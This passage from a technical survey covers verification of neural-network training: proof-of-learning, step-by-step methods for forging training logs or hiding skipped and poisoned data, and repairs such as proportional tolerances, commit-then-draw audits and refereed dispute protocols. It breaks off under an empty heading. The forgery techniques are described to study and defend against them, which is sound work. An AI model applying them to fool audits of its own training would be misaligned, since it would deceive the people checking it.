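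Their tests support the conjecture. For LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, going backwards took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. Larger backward steps would have needed fewer computations, but their errors quickly became too large. With the two ResNet models, 50 backward steps left errors of 4.8% and 1.6% of the reference distance, far more than the 0.1% and 0.2% of an honest one-step replay. The code's default L2 limit, which goes with a stride of 100, would still have accepted both, so the verifier needs a tight tolerance to reject them. When they reversed all 50 steps of a short run, the resulting weights failed the test for a random start.

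The thief's remaining option is to train forwards with an extra term in the loss function that pulls the new model towards the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues argue that this fails because the thief would have to declare the term, which refers to weights that have no proof of their own. The thief can't easily hide the pull by altering the training data instead, because the term doesn't depend on the data and so provides no gradient to guide the changes. A search without gradients took far more computation than training.

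The argument that a spoof saves no computation covers only the strategies that Jia and colleagues thought of, and it mostly treats the forger's task as finding exact training steps. But the verifier accepts anything within the tolerance, which may be much easier to produce. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, largely the same team, concede that the original work had no formal security analysis and present spoofs that take less computation than training. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues still considered the weakness unrepaired.

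### What ownership claims and distributed training need from the log

An owner who wants to convince a court needs nearly all the measures described above. The timestamp shows who published first, encryption keeps the thief from copying the log, and the data hashes and the check on the starting weights make a log harder to fake. Even then, the proof covers only those exact weights, so it does not show that a competitor's model is an imitation trained on the original's answers.

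The owner also has to reveal a lot of data. If the verifier replays one step per epoch, it repeats 0.3% of the training but must see about 40% of the dataset, because it draws a different batch from each of 200 epochs. Jia and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would hide the data from the verifier but require more computation.

In the distributed case, each worker receives a few batches, trains on them for several steps and then synchronizes its weights with the model owner. Since the owner supplied the starting weights and the data, the log needs only the later checkpoints and any random choices the worker made. It needs no timestamp, and the argument about working backwards is largely irrelevant, because the worker has no finished model to work back from.

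The model owner needs to know how often a check catches skipped or falsified steps, but Jia and colleagues did not test this with a group of workers. The largest-update rule could miss a worker that does nothing for part of its assignment. Their setup also differs from clusters that average gradients after every step, where one worker's log is enough to replay at most one step.

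## Forged training logs and the repairs proposed

Proof-of-learning is secure only if a forger needs a lot of computation to produce a log that replays correctly. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to forge such logs with little computation, in the same year that Jia and colleagues proposed the scheme. Simpler attacks followed. Each attack exploits something the prover is free to choose, such as the data, the learning rate or the intermediate weights, and most of the repairs remove that freedom.

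### Fitting the data to invented weights

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Zhang and colleagues instead alter images to control the gradient, and therefore the weights that the verifier's replay produces. This works because the forger supplies the dataset and the verifier has no other copy. The hashes in the log show only that the data have not changed since the forger hashed them.

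In the simplest version, the forger trains a new model briefly and then jumps to the stolen weights in a single step. To justify the jump, it looks for noise R that, added to a batch X, makes the following sum as small as possible:

distance( W − η · g(W, X + R), W(stolen) ) + size of R

This attack did not work. On CIFAR-10, after about as much computing time as honest training takes, the L2 error was 28% of the reference distance, compared with 3.3% for an honest log. Fang and colleagues could not get it to work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while an update of ResNet-20 has about 270,000. A batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, so this count alone does not rule out the attack on such a small model. For ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, the batch has far fewer values than the update.

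The version that worked aims for almost no update at all:

1. The forger draws random starting weights from the required distribution. It then rearranges them so that the largest value goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, the next largest where the stolen model has its next largest, and so on.
2. It places checkpoints at equal distances between the start and the stolen model, so close together that neighbours differ by less than the tolerance.
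3. It alters the images in each interval until their gradients are nearly zero.

When the verifier replays an interval, the weights hardly move. The next logged checkpoint is within the tolerance of the previous one, so the interval passes.

Rearranging the random draws in the first step brings the starting weights closer to the stolen ones. If the stolen weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 and the random draws are −0.1, 0.4 and 0, the forger starts from 0.4, −0.1 and 0, which lowers the L2 distance from 0.73 to 0.17. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect the rearrangement because it depends only on which values occur, not on their positions. The third step is fairly easy because a model has a small gradient on an image it already classifies correctly and confidently. The forger only has to make the images easier to classify, which takes changes too small to see.

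The forger saves computation by claiming a much shorter training run. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per forged step, so a forged log of 1,000 steps would take 31,000, or 40% of the number in an honest run of 78,000 steps. The forger can't shorten the log too far, because the gaps between checkpoints would then exceed those in an honest log. Above a certain length, forging takes longer than training. The table gives the range between these limits for a stride of 100. Its last column is an estimate that assumes forging time is proportional to the number of steps.

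| Data and model | Steps, altering one batch at a time | Steps, altering a whole interval at once | Lowest cost as a share of training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 38% |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 | 3% |

These savings are disputed. Fang and colleagues timed the published code and found that one round of altering a batch takes about as long as 14 gradient computations, while Zhang and colleagues count three. With ten rounds per step, Fang and colleagues' figure would make even the 1,000-step forgery slower than honest training. That is hard to reconcile with the running times Zhang and colleagues report.

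The attack also worked when the owner and the forger used different halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier can't expose it by comparing the two datasets. But the attack needs a generous tolerance, which in the CIFAR-100 experiment let an interval be off by 10% of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues cut the tolerance and the stride to about a tenth, the search for suitable images failed, partly because machine-learning software adds small constants to keep calculations stable, and these stop gradients from reaching zero. The verifier sets the stride, so it could block this attack by choosing a short one.

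### A learning rate close to zero

Fang and colleagues found a way to make the updates small with much less work. An update is the learning rate times the gradient, so a forger who declares a tiny learning rate does not need to alter any images. The forger places checkpoints on a straight line between random initial weights and the stolen weights, and fills in the rest of the log with arbitrary data.

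A short stride does not stop this attack. Suppose the starting weights are 71 away from the stolen weights, about the average distance Fang and colleagues measured between independently trained ResNet-20 models. A forger that claims 78,000 steps and logs every one moves the weights by 0.0009 per step. Honest one-step replays of this model differ by up to 0.1% of the reference distance, or 0.07, so any fixed tolerance that accepts honest replays also accepts the forged steps.

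For each checkpoint, the forger does one addition per weight, which takes less computation than running the model once. Fang and colleagues report that this is more than 40 times faster than the earlier attack. In their experiments with ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, they assumed a verifier that replays every interval, and every forged interval still passed, so checking more of the log does not help against this attack.

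The attack also transfers more easily to other settings, because it does not depend on the architecture or the dataset, and the forger needs to know only the stolen weights and the approximate tolerance. However, the forger must declare the tiny learning rate. A verifier checking an unknown developer's log may have no grounds to object, since developers do lower the learning rate late in training, but a client that fixed the learning-rate schedule in advance would reject the log immediately.

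### Genuine updates as decoys

The original rule of replaying the Q largest updates in each epoch gives the forger another opening. Jia and colleagues had already warned that a forger who knows Q could prepare that many genuine updates. Fang and colleagues carried this out:

1. The forger places one checkpoint per epoch on the line between a random start and the stolen weights.
2. From each of these checkpoints, it trains for Q intervals at a high learning rate, which produces large but genuine updates.
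3. It fills the rest of the epoch with evenly spaced weights that lead to the next epoch's checkpoint, and keeps these steps smaller than the genuine ones.

With Q set to 5, the verifier selected the five genuine updates every time. The forger only needs to train on the steps the verifier will replay. At a stride of 1, this is five steps out of 390, or 1.3% of the training. If the verifier replays half of the run, the forger has to train for half of it.

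Checking only the largest updates assumes that they are representative, meaning that if any update in the log is wrong, at least one of the largest is wrong too. Fang and colleagues argue that selecting updates by their individual sizes can't guarantee this. They don't know how to find a representative selection smaller than the whole log.

### Why there is no proof of security

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove proof-of-learning secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Part of the difficulty is choosing the tolerance. They prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts any given share of honest steps, but to calculate it, the verifier would have to know how rounding noise is distributed at every set of weights and on the prover's hardware. They similarly prove that there is a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a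 given limit. If this is smaller than the tolerance that honest steps need, no tolerance satisfies both requirements.

The other difficulty is that a thief who knows the final weights may be able to find genuine training steps that lead to them, using less computation than training took. If a problem has only one best solution, anyone who trains for long enough arrives at the same weights. Neural networks have many good solutions, and it is unknown whether knowing one of them makes it possible to reach it with less computation.

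Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that a training path leading to a stolen model is hard to find. They tested, for every training example, whether an update on that example alone would bring a forger's model closer to the stolen one. None did, either at the random start or after 200 epochs of training. Generating artificial data also failed, because changes that brought the weights closer tended to increase the training loss. Even when the forger could manipulate the optimizer, its model was far from the target after as much computation as honest training uses. They believe that no low-computation method exists at present, but they can't rule one out.

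The first difficulty disappears if the verifier can recompute steps bit for bit, which has become much more practical since 2022. With no tolerance for error, a forger can't move gradually towards the stolen weights, so at least one interval must contain a jump that does not replay. The second difficulty remains, but it matters mainly in ownership disputes.

### Different data, nearly the same update

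The attacks so far falsify the weights. A model owner who has an honest log can instead keep the weights and falsify the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. They consider a person who asks a company to delete their data and remove its influence from a model. The company could retrain without the data and present the log as evidence. It could also leave the model unchanged and edit the old log:

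1. It finds every step whose batch contains the person's data.
2. For each of these steps, it draws many random batches that do not contain the data.
3. It logs the batch whose update comes closest to the original one.

Forging works because a batch gradient is an average. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 examples per batch, replacing one example moves the updated weights by a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the two examples' gradients. Large batches have similar average gradients even if they share no examples. The mean squared difference between the gradients of two random batches of b examples is 2σ²/b, where σ² is the variance of the gradient from example to example. Thudi and colleagues prove that forging succeeds at any tolerance above zero if the owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data.

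In 100 trials on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the method's L2 error was around 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. Batch size affected the error far more than the number of examples available to choose from. With only 1,000 examples to choose from, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

An L2 error of 10⁻⁶, spread evenly over the roughly 62,000 weights of LeNet-5, is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per weight, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.1. A tolerance that allows for differences between chips would therefore probably accept the forged step. A bit-exact comparison would probably reject it, because all 62,000 weights have to match. Thudi and colleagues assumed that rounding makes bit-exact comparison impossible, but that is no longer true in general.

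*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* extends forging to nearly every example in a dataset, so that a model's owner can deny that an example was in the training data after an outsider has correctly inferred that it was. The method finds one substitute batch that avoids a whole section of the dataset and uses it for every example in that section. For 50,000 examples, with 200 candidate batches per step, this takes about 1,700 times fewer gradient computations than forging a log for each example separately. The denials were valid for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

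"Valid" has a weaker meaning here than in a replay. The owner retrains on the substitute batches and gets a slightly different model. The denial counts as valid if the usual membership tests give the same answers on both models. The new log would replay correctly at every step, but its final weights would not match the hash of the model the owner released.

Forging fails for unusual examples. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* proves this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on one example at a time. If an example has a feature that no combination of the others can reproduce, none of the others gives the same gradient. This probably makes forging less useful to a saboteur than to a company avoiding a deletion request. To hide a backdoor, a provider would need clean examples that produce the same gradient as poisoned ones, but these experiments replaced ordinary examples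 with others of the same kind.

### Matching the repairs to the attacks

No single repair stops all these attacks. The table shows which repair addresses each attack and what it does not fix. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed deriving the data order and starting weights from the data.

| Attack | Repair | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
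| Images altered to fit invented weights | Short stride; data order and starting weights derived from the data | Trying many datasets in search of a convenient start |
| Learning rate close to zero | Tolerance in proportion to the update, or bit-exact comparison | Manipulation within the tolerance |
| Genuine updates as decoys | Random selection after the prover has submitted the log | A few wrong intervals that the sample misses |
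| Substitute batches | Data order derived from the data, or bit-exact comparison | Differences too small for the check to recognize |
| Copied log or stolen final weights | Time-stamped commitment | Fraud where nobody has an earlier claim |

Fang and colleagues propose the proportional tolerance themselves. If u is the update in the log and u′ the one from the replay, the verifier accepts the interval only if

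‖u − u′‖ < α · min(‖u‖, ‖u′‖)

Suppose a forger logs an update of length 0.09 and the replay moves the weights by 0.00001. The difference is about 0.09, far more than the smaller update, so the verifier rejects the logged update. With α = 1, this rule rejected both the near-zero learning rate and the altered images. An honest model passed in all five runs, even with a learning rate a hundredth of the usual one. But α = 1 is lenient, since it can accept an update that points almost 60 degrees away from the replayed one. At α = 0.1, the largest angle it can accept is about 6 degrees.

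Random selection works well against decoys because nearly all the other intervals are false. If 385 of the 390 updates in an epoch are invented, one random replay hits an invented update 98.7% of the time. However, the verifier also has to recognize that update as wrong. A forger could combine the decoys with a near-zero learning rate everywhere else, and a fixed tolerance would then accept any update the verifier draws. Random selection therefore also needs the proportional tolerance or a bit-exact comparison.

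Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the whole dataset. A public random number generator then uses the seed to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering even one image changes all three, so training no longer passes through the weights for which the forger designed that image. The fixed order also prevents the model's owner from picking convenient substitute batches. Honest developers only have to settle the dataset before training and use the prescribed seed. A forger could still try one dataset after another, but Choi and colleagues argue that finding starting weights that lead to a particular model may be prohibitively hard. Fixed seeds don't prevent forgeries that use a near-zero learning rate, because the data then have almost no effect on the weights.

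The original scheme's time-stamp is still the simplest defense against theft, no matter how well the thief's log replays. Fang and colleagues add that the prover should commit to all its data when it submits the log, rather than produce only the data for the steps the verifier selects. But a time-stamp does not help a client whose provider sells them a model that nobody has trained before.

### Testing what the model remembers

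Choi and colleagues also propose a check that replays nothing. It uses the fact that a language model temporarily does better on text it has just been trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the average loss on held-out text is 3.0 both before and after an interval, and the loss on d falls from 3.0 to 2.8, the memorization of d rises from 0 to 0.2. The verifier computes this for a small sample of the examples declared for each interval. It can test every interval because it only has to run the model on these examples, without computing gradients. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

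In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion weights, memorization of a text peaked at the checkpoint right after the model saw it, then faded. The peak was clearer in the larger Pythia model. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a false data order. Invented checkpoints should not show it either, so the test can expose a forger that the replay sample missed.

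The test also puts an upper limit on how much declared data a provider skipped, which makes it useful for finding lazy providers. The verifier first finds the 10th percentile of the changes in memorization for held-out text. If the provider skipped all the declared examples, about 10% of them should also fall below that value. If only 2% do, the provider skipped at most about 20% of the examples (2/10), ignoring sampling error.

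The memorization test is much weaker against added data. If a provider trains on everything it declared and secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, the model still memorizes the declared text as expected. The verifier can't test for the poisoned documents without knowing what they are. Replay would reveal them, but only in the intervals the verifier checks. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples, so they concentrate on larger deviations. They also describe their methods as a first proposal without provable security.

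### What a worker is still free to choose

An outsider auditing a whole provider faces all of these attacks, but a client can rule out most of them by prescribing the data, the seed and the learning-rate schedule. The provider still reports the intermediate weights, so it can deviate within the tolerance in each interval, as in the adaptive attack that Su and colleagues tested, and do anything in intervals the client does not check.

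A worker in an operator's cluster has even less freedom, because it chooses none of its inputs and the operator applies the learning rate. It returns one gradient, which has only one correct value apart from rounding.

Versions of two of the attacks still work here if the tolerance is too loose. If the true gradient has a length of 0.5 and the operator accepts any result within 1, a worker can return zeros without computing anything. Setting the tolerance in proportion to the gradient's length prevents this. The averaging that makes forging possible also helps a worker that processes only part of its share. If it uses 900 of 1,000 examples, its gradient typically differs from the correct one by about 1% of the spread between individual examples' gradients, so the tolerance has to be smaller than that. The limits that Su and colleagues measured were tight enough to detect a missing tenth of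 a batch.

An operator could also adapt the memorization test to look for workers that regularly skip their work. If none do, the model should memorize each worker's assigned examples about equally well. This test would not expose a worker that cheats in only a few steps. In any step the operator does not recompute, such a worker can return any gradient within the size limit without forging a log.

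## Fixing the log before the sample is drawn, and settling disputes

Checking randomly chosen steps protects a verifier only if the prover has fixed its whole log before anyone knows which steps will be chosen. Even then, a small sample usually misses a single wrong step. A client that wants to find such a step can hire two providers to each run the whole job, then settle any disagreement between them with very little computation of its own.

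### Commit, draw, open

In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the client first publishes the task and the acceptance limits. The audit then follows a fixed order:

1. The provider trains the model. For every interval, it keeps the weights at both ends, the optimizer state at the start and the other details that a replay requires.
2. It publishes the root of a Merkle tree over this evidence, along with a commitment to the final weights.
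3. A random draw selects the intervals for the audit.
4. The provider hands over the evidence for these intervals only, with the hashes that link it to the published root.
5. A committee of verifiers, most of whom must be honest, replays the intervals. The client pays only if all of them pass.

If the sample were drawn before the provider committed to its log, the provider could see which intervals were selected and compute only those. If ten of 1,000 intervals were selected, it would do 1% of the training and pass every check. The rules also have to treat missing evidence as a failed check. Otherwise the provider could claim to have lost the data for any interval it had falsified.

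The verifier can make the draw itself, but then nobody else can tell whether it picked intervals to suit the provider. Nguyen and colleagues propose using the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which does not exist yet when the provider commits. Computing the selection from the commitment alone is riskier, because the provider can change an irrelevant detail in the log, compute the new root, see which intervals it selects and try again. If a tenth of the intervals are false and the verifier draws 29, a false log passes 4.7% of the time, so the provider needs about 21 attempts on average. Each attempt takes only a few hashes.

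*ReplayAudit* (2026) lists an earlier scheme that used this order, VeriML (2021), in which the prover commits to its training iterations and then proves randomly selected ones cryptographically. In *ReplayAudit*'s scheme, the provider seals a record of measurements for every step. The verifier groups the steps by these measurements and draws at random from each group, so it can give unusual steps extra attention while keeping its choice unpredictable.

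The provider has to store the evidence for every interval until the draw. For a model with 8 billion weights, one checkpoint with Adam's running averages takes 96 GB, so a log with 1,000 intervals takes 96 TB. The simplest way to reduce storage is to use a longer stride. When Su and colleagues increased it from 1 to 2,000 steps for Qwen3, storage and transmission fell by a factor of 1,996. At that stride, the audit added 14.3% to the computation of unverified training.

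### Why neighbouring intervals must share an endpoint

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and honest training raises it by 2 in every interval. The provider wants to deliver the value 9 after two intervals. If it is allowed to supply the start and end of each interval separately, it can submit one interval from 0 to 2 and another from 7 to 9. The jump from 2 to 7 lies between the intervals, so a verifier could replay the whole log and find that every interval is correct.

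If the log contains only one checkpoint between the two intervals, the provider has to submit the sequence 0, 2, 9. Replaying the second interval from 2 gives 4 instead of 9, so a random check of that interval can find the jump.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their framework, SciCheck. It does not require the committed segments (their name for intervals) to form one continuous run, so a scientist could commit segments from an honest run and submit a different model. They suggest comparing hashes to check that each segment ends with the weights that start the next, and that the last ends with the submitted model. A verifier can check the entire log this way, because the comparisons require no replay and 1,000 intervals need only 1,000 of them.

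The suggested comparison covers only the weights. SciCheck records the optimizer state at the start of each segment but not at the end, so a prover could replace Adam's running averages between two segments. To prevent this, the hash at each boundary must cover both the weights and the optimizer state.

### Committing one epoch at a time

SciCheck reduces storage by committing to checkpoints one epoch at a time. At the end of each epoch, the scientist publishes a Merkle root for that epoch's checkpoints. A draw then selects segments to keep, and the scientist deletes the rest. For a model with 300,000 weights, this method reduced peak storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. Across all the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

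The saving introduces a weakness, because the scientist learns the results of early draws while training continues. If the verifier checks ten segments in a run of 25 epochs, the scientist sees the tenth draw with nearly two epochs left on average, and can fabricate the rest without risk of being checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the scientist can't use past draws to predict later ones.

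They tested the spot-check on the forger described earlier, which logs unchanged weights for the stretches it skips. With ten segments of 50 steps, 31% to 49% of the forgeries passed when a tenth of the run was missing, and none passed when half was missing. The formula predicts at most 35% and 0.1%, respectively. The chance of detecting a single tampered segment was only 1.5% to 12%. The models had at most 500,000 weights, and the team did not implement the ledger or the draws after each epoch.

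### Two parties and a referee

A client can hire two providers to run the same training job and compare their final weights. If one provider is honest and honest results are bit-exact, even one wrong step in a million will make the weights differ. The client then has to find out which provider is right. Repeating the whole job would settle this, but a client who could do that would not need the providers.

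Refereed delegation takes less computation to settle a dispute. The two parties search for one small operation on which they disagree, and a referee recomputes only that operation. Arun and colleagues adapted the method from a protocol that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013 for ordinary computer programs.

The search compares hashes of the two parties' training states. Both parties start from the same weights, so their hashes match at step 0, but they differ at the end. The referee asks for the hashes at the midpoint, then continues with the first half if they differ or the second half if they match. The table shows the first rounds for a run of a million steps in which one party deviates at step 300,000 and the states stay different from then on.

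| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Range still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | Different | 0 to 500,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | Same | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| 3 | 375,000 | Different | 250,000 to 375,000 |
| 4 | 312,500 | Different | 250,000 to 312,500 |
| 5 | 281,250 | Same | 281,250 to 312,500 |

Each round halves the range of disputed steps, so 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The parties send 40 hashes in all, or 1,280 bytes. A run of a billion steps would need 30 rounds.

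A cheater can send false hashes during the search, but this only changes where the search ends. The two parties' hashes always match at the start of the disputed range and differ at its end. When only one step remains, the parties therefore agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so at least one party's result is wrong. The referee can then search the operations within that step in the same way. If the step has 10,000 operations, this takes another 14 rounds.

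### How Verde finds the disputed operation

Binary search requires the parties to quickly produce a hash for any step. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing a million states would take 96 petabytes, and hashing them at 15 seconds each would take 174 days. In Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, each party stores only a limited number of checkpoints and sends the hashes of all these checkpoints at once.

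With 100 checkpoints in a run of a million steps, the first exchange narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both parties rerun these, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the second exchange narrows it to 100. They rerun those and hash every state, so the third exchange identifies the disputed step. By then, each party has repeated about 1% of the training. With 20 checkpoints at a time, they need five exchanges and repeat about 5%.

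Arun and colleagues estimate that storing 20 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few hundred gigabytes, and storing 100 takes a few terabytes. They count only the weights, but to resume training with Adam, the parties also need its running averages. Including these triples the storage to about 1.9 TB for 20 checkpoints and 9.6 TB for 100.

Once they know the disputed step, both parties run it again and record every operation, including those that compute the gradient and update the optimizer. Each record lists the operation, the source of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of a checkpoint in the earlier search is already the Merkle root of these records, so neither party can now present a different calculation. The referee looks for the first record on which the parties differ.

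Suppose the step consists of two operations, a = 3 · x and b = a + 1, and x is 2. The correct results are 6 and 7. A dishonest party can deviate in the second operation in several ways:

- It claims that the operation was b = a + 2. The referee sees from the client's description of the model that this is wrong.
- It uses 7 instead of 6 as the value of a. Both parties have already agreed that the first operation produced 6, so the referee only needs to compare hashes. If the disputed input is a weight from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for its Merkle path.
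- It uses the right operation and input but reports 8. Only in this case does the referee have to calculate 6 + 1.

Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also divide large operations. The largest multiplication in attention, for example, splits into parts that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Even a client with an ordinary computer could therefore act as referee if it has the starting weights, the training data and a description of the model.

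In their announcement of Verde, Arun and colleagues also mention a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as a possible referee. Their paper leaves this to future work because the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

The main computational burden is that two parties do the whole job. With the overhead of RepOps, the library that makes their results identical, the total for a model with a billion weights is about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary FP32 run on an A100, and 9.5 times on a T4. Both are far below the factor of ten thousand for cryptographic proofs. Arun and colleagues measured the overhead of RepOps and the time for hashing. They calculated the share of training that a dispute repeats, rather than measuring it, and did not report timings for a complete dispute.

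### One honest party and identical bits

Verde needs only one honest party, however many are dishonest. If parties return different results, the referee settles the disputes one after another, and the honest result wins each time. The client therefore needs only one more party than there are dishonest ones, as in the scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues.

If all the parties are dishonest and return the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts that result. If their false results differ, the referee rules against all but one of the parties and accepts the remaining result, which is also false. Arun and colleagues therefore want parties that are unlikely to collude and do not depend on the same data centre.

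It may be enough for the parties to have opposing interests. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), which applies the idea to choosing the better of two models, notes that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees in that case, and points to existing systems that reward participants for telling the truth. A reward is less convincing protection when both providers would benefit from the same backdoor, or when one can bribe the other with more than the reward.

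Verde also needs bit-exact results. If two honest machines round one number differently, the search leads the referee to that operation, and the referee rules against the machine whose result differs from the referee's. Allowing a tolerance would not solve this, because honest runs drift apart, and two states can be just within the tolerance at one step and just outside it at the next.

RepOps guarantees identical results only for FP32 on a single GPU, so the published version of Verde cannot reliably settle disputes over training on a large cluster. Newer methods for exact sums across several GPUs could remove this obstacle, but someone would first have to build them into the dispute protocol.

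### What Gensyn had deployed by late 2026

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, set out to build a network where strangers rent out computing power for machine learning. In December 2025, it announced that users had trained more than two million models on its test network (Gensyn, 2025). The announcement gives no figures for model sizes or for disputes settled with Verde, so it is not evidence that the protocol works under attack.

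By late 2026, the network's focus had changed. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* presents the network's main purpose as "AI oracles", models that decide questions such as who has won a bet on an information market. They run in Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which returns identical bits on any supported hardware, so anyone can repeat a decision. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, in *Introducing REE*, explain that each run produces a text and a receipt that ties the text to the model, prompt and settings.

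This applies the work on reproducible arithmetic to finished models, where a run is short and anyone can repeat all of it. Gensyn does not appear to have announced a Verde dispute over a real training job, so it is still unknown how well the protocol works for training outside the laboratory.

### Replay on the trainer's own machine

Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation. Liu and Sharma replay only about 1% of updates, and they leave this work to the trainer. A program on the trainer's machine observes the training and produces a certificate that a verifier can check without repeating any of it. At every update, the program

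1. records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update;
2. records a fingerprint of the new weights and optimizer state;
3. derives a random number from these records and replays the update if the number falls within the chosen 1%;
4. signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The verifier checks that each update begins with the fingerprints the previous one ended with, and that the certificate contains the finished model's fingerprint. This doesn't require the trainer to store a checkpoint for every step.

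Hashing all the weights at every update would take too long, so Liu and Sharma use a faster fingerprint, which they call a sketch. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix with l columns and hashes the product. For a row of three weights and a single column (1, 2, 3), leaving out a scaling factor, the product is

a + 2b + 3c

Changing any one weight changes this sum, but changing two can leave it the same, for example if a rises by 2 and b falls by 1. In general, a change that the sketch does not reveal must affect at least l + 1 weights in a row.

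To replay an update, the program needs the state from before it. It copies the optimizer state to the computer's ordinary memory while training continues, and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. The trainer can save time by copying less often and replaying from the last copy. If copying takes as long as replaying one update, the paper's formula shows that copying about every 14 updates takes the least time overall.

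On the reference run, which trained a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is a small overhead for a record of every update. However, Liu and Sharma measured it on only two GPUs. These GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, so the program could copy without delaying the training. The measurements are therefore weak evidence of the overhead on a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

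### What the near-certain detection depends on

Liu and Sharma tested the certificate by adding, removing and replacing training sequences. Replaying 1% of updates exposed the changes almost every time at the levels earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread the changes evenly over the run. At this replay rate, a 99% chance of detection requires 459 wrong updates, and an attacker who packs the poison into a few batches, as described earlier, can poison the model with far fewer.

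Their soundness theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that k wrong updates all escape:

chance of escape ≤ ε^k

Here ε is the largest chance that a single wrong update goes undetected. For an update that changes the sketch or the optimizer state, this chance is 99%, because the program detects the error only if it replays that update. A single poisoned batch would normally cause such an update, so the theorem guarantees a 1% chance of catching it.

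The promise is far weaker if the attacker leaves the optimizer state correct and changes the weights without changing the sketch. During a replay, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. It therefore catches such an update with a probability of

1% × changed weights / all weights

Suppose the sketch has 20 columns, so that a hidden change affects at least 21 weights. In a model with 2.02 billion weights, the chance of detection could be as low as one in ten billion. Because the theorem must hold even if every wrong update is this hard to detect, it would guarantee only a 0.01% chance of detection if a million updates were wrong.

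An attacker would probably find it hard to do much damage with so few weights. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model with 100 million weights so that it behaved differently on chosen texts while its sketch stayed the same. The sketch detected every altered model. But this attack replaced the final weights after honest training, rather than inserting a wrong update during training. For wrong updates, the experiments make the worst case look unlikely, but they don't raise the chance of detection above the 1% replay rate.

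### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

All these figures assume that the program makes the draws, replays the selected updates and keeps its signing keys secret. But the trainer controls the machine the program runs on. If the trainer extracts the keys, it can sign a certificate for training that never took place, with invented replays that all succeed. The schemes of Su and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues avoid this risk because the verifier replays the intervals itself.

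The theoretical version uses a virtual machine that proves cryptographically that it ran the right program. The practical version saves time by using an obfuscated virtual machine, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, modify or imitate it. They had an AI agent based on Kimi K3 spend eight hours trying to forge a certificate, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the program is completely secure. A determined company would have months to try and could assign its own engineers.

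A trainer could also stop whenever a replay exposes a false update and start again. The verifier therefore registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a rejection. Liu and Sharma add that, at a replay rate of 1%, a dishonest trainer would need 100 full training runs on average to obtain one valid certificate. That average holds only if each run contains about 458 false updates. A trainer with a single false update has a 99% chance of passing on the first attempt.

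## Recomputation against hardware faults in large training runs

Most schemes against dishonest providers have run only in small experiments. At full scale, developers use recomputation mainly to find broken chips. They are looking for silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal. Memory usually has error-correcting codes that repair or report flipped bits, but arithmetic circuits mostly lack such protection. The training program treats the wrong number as valid, and gradient averaging then spreads its effect to every worker.

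### How often large runs report it

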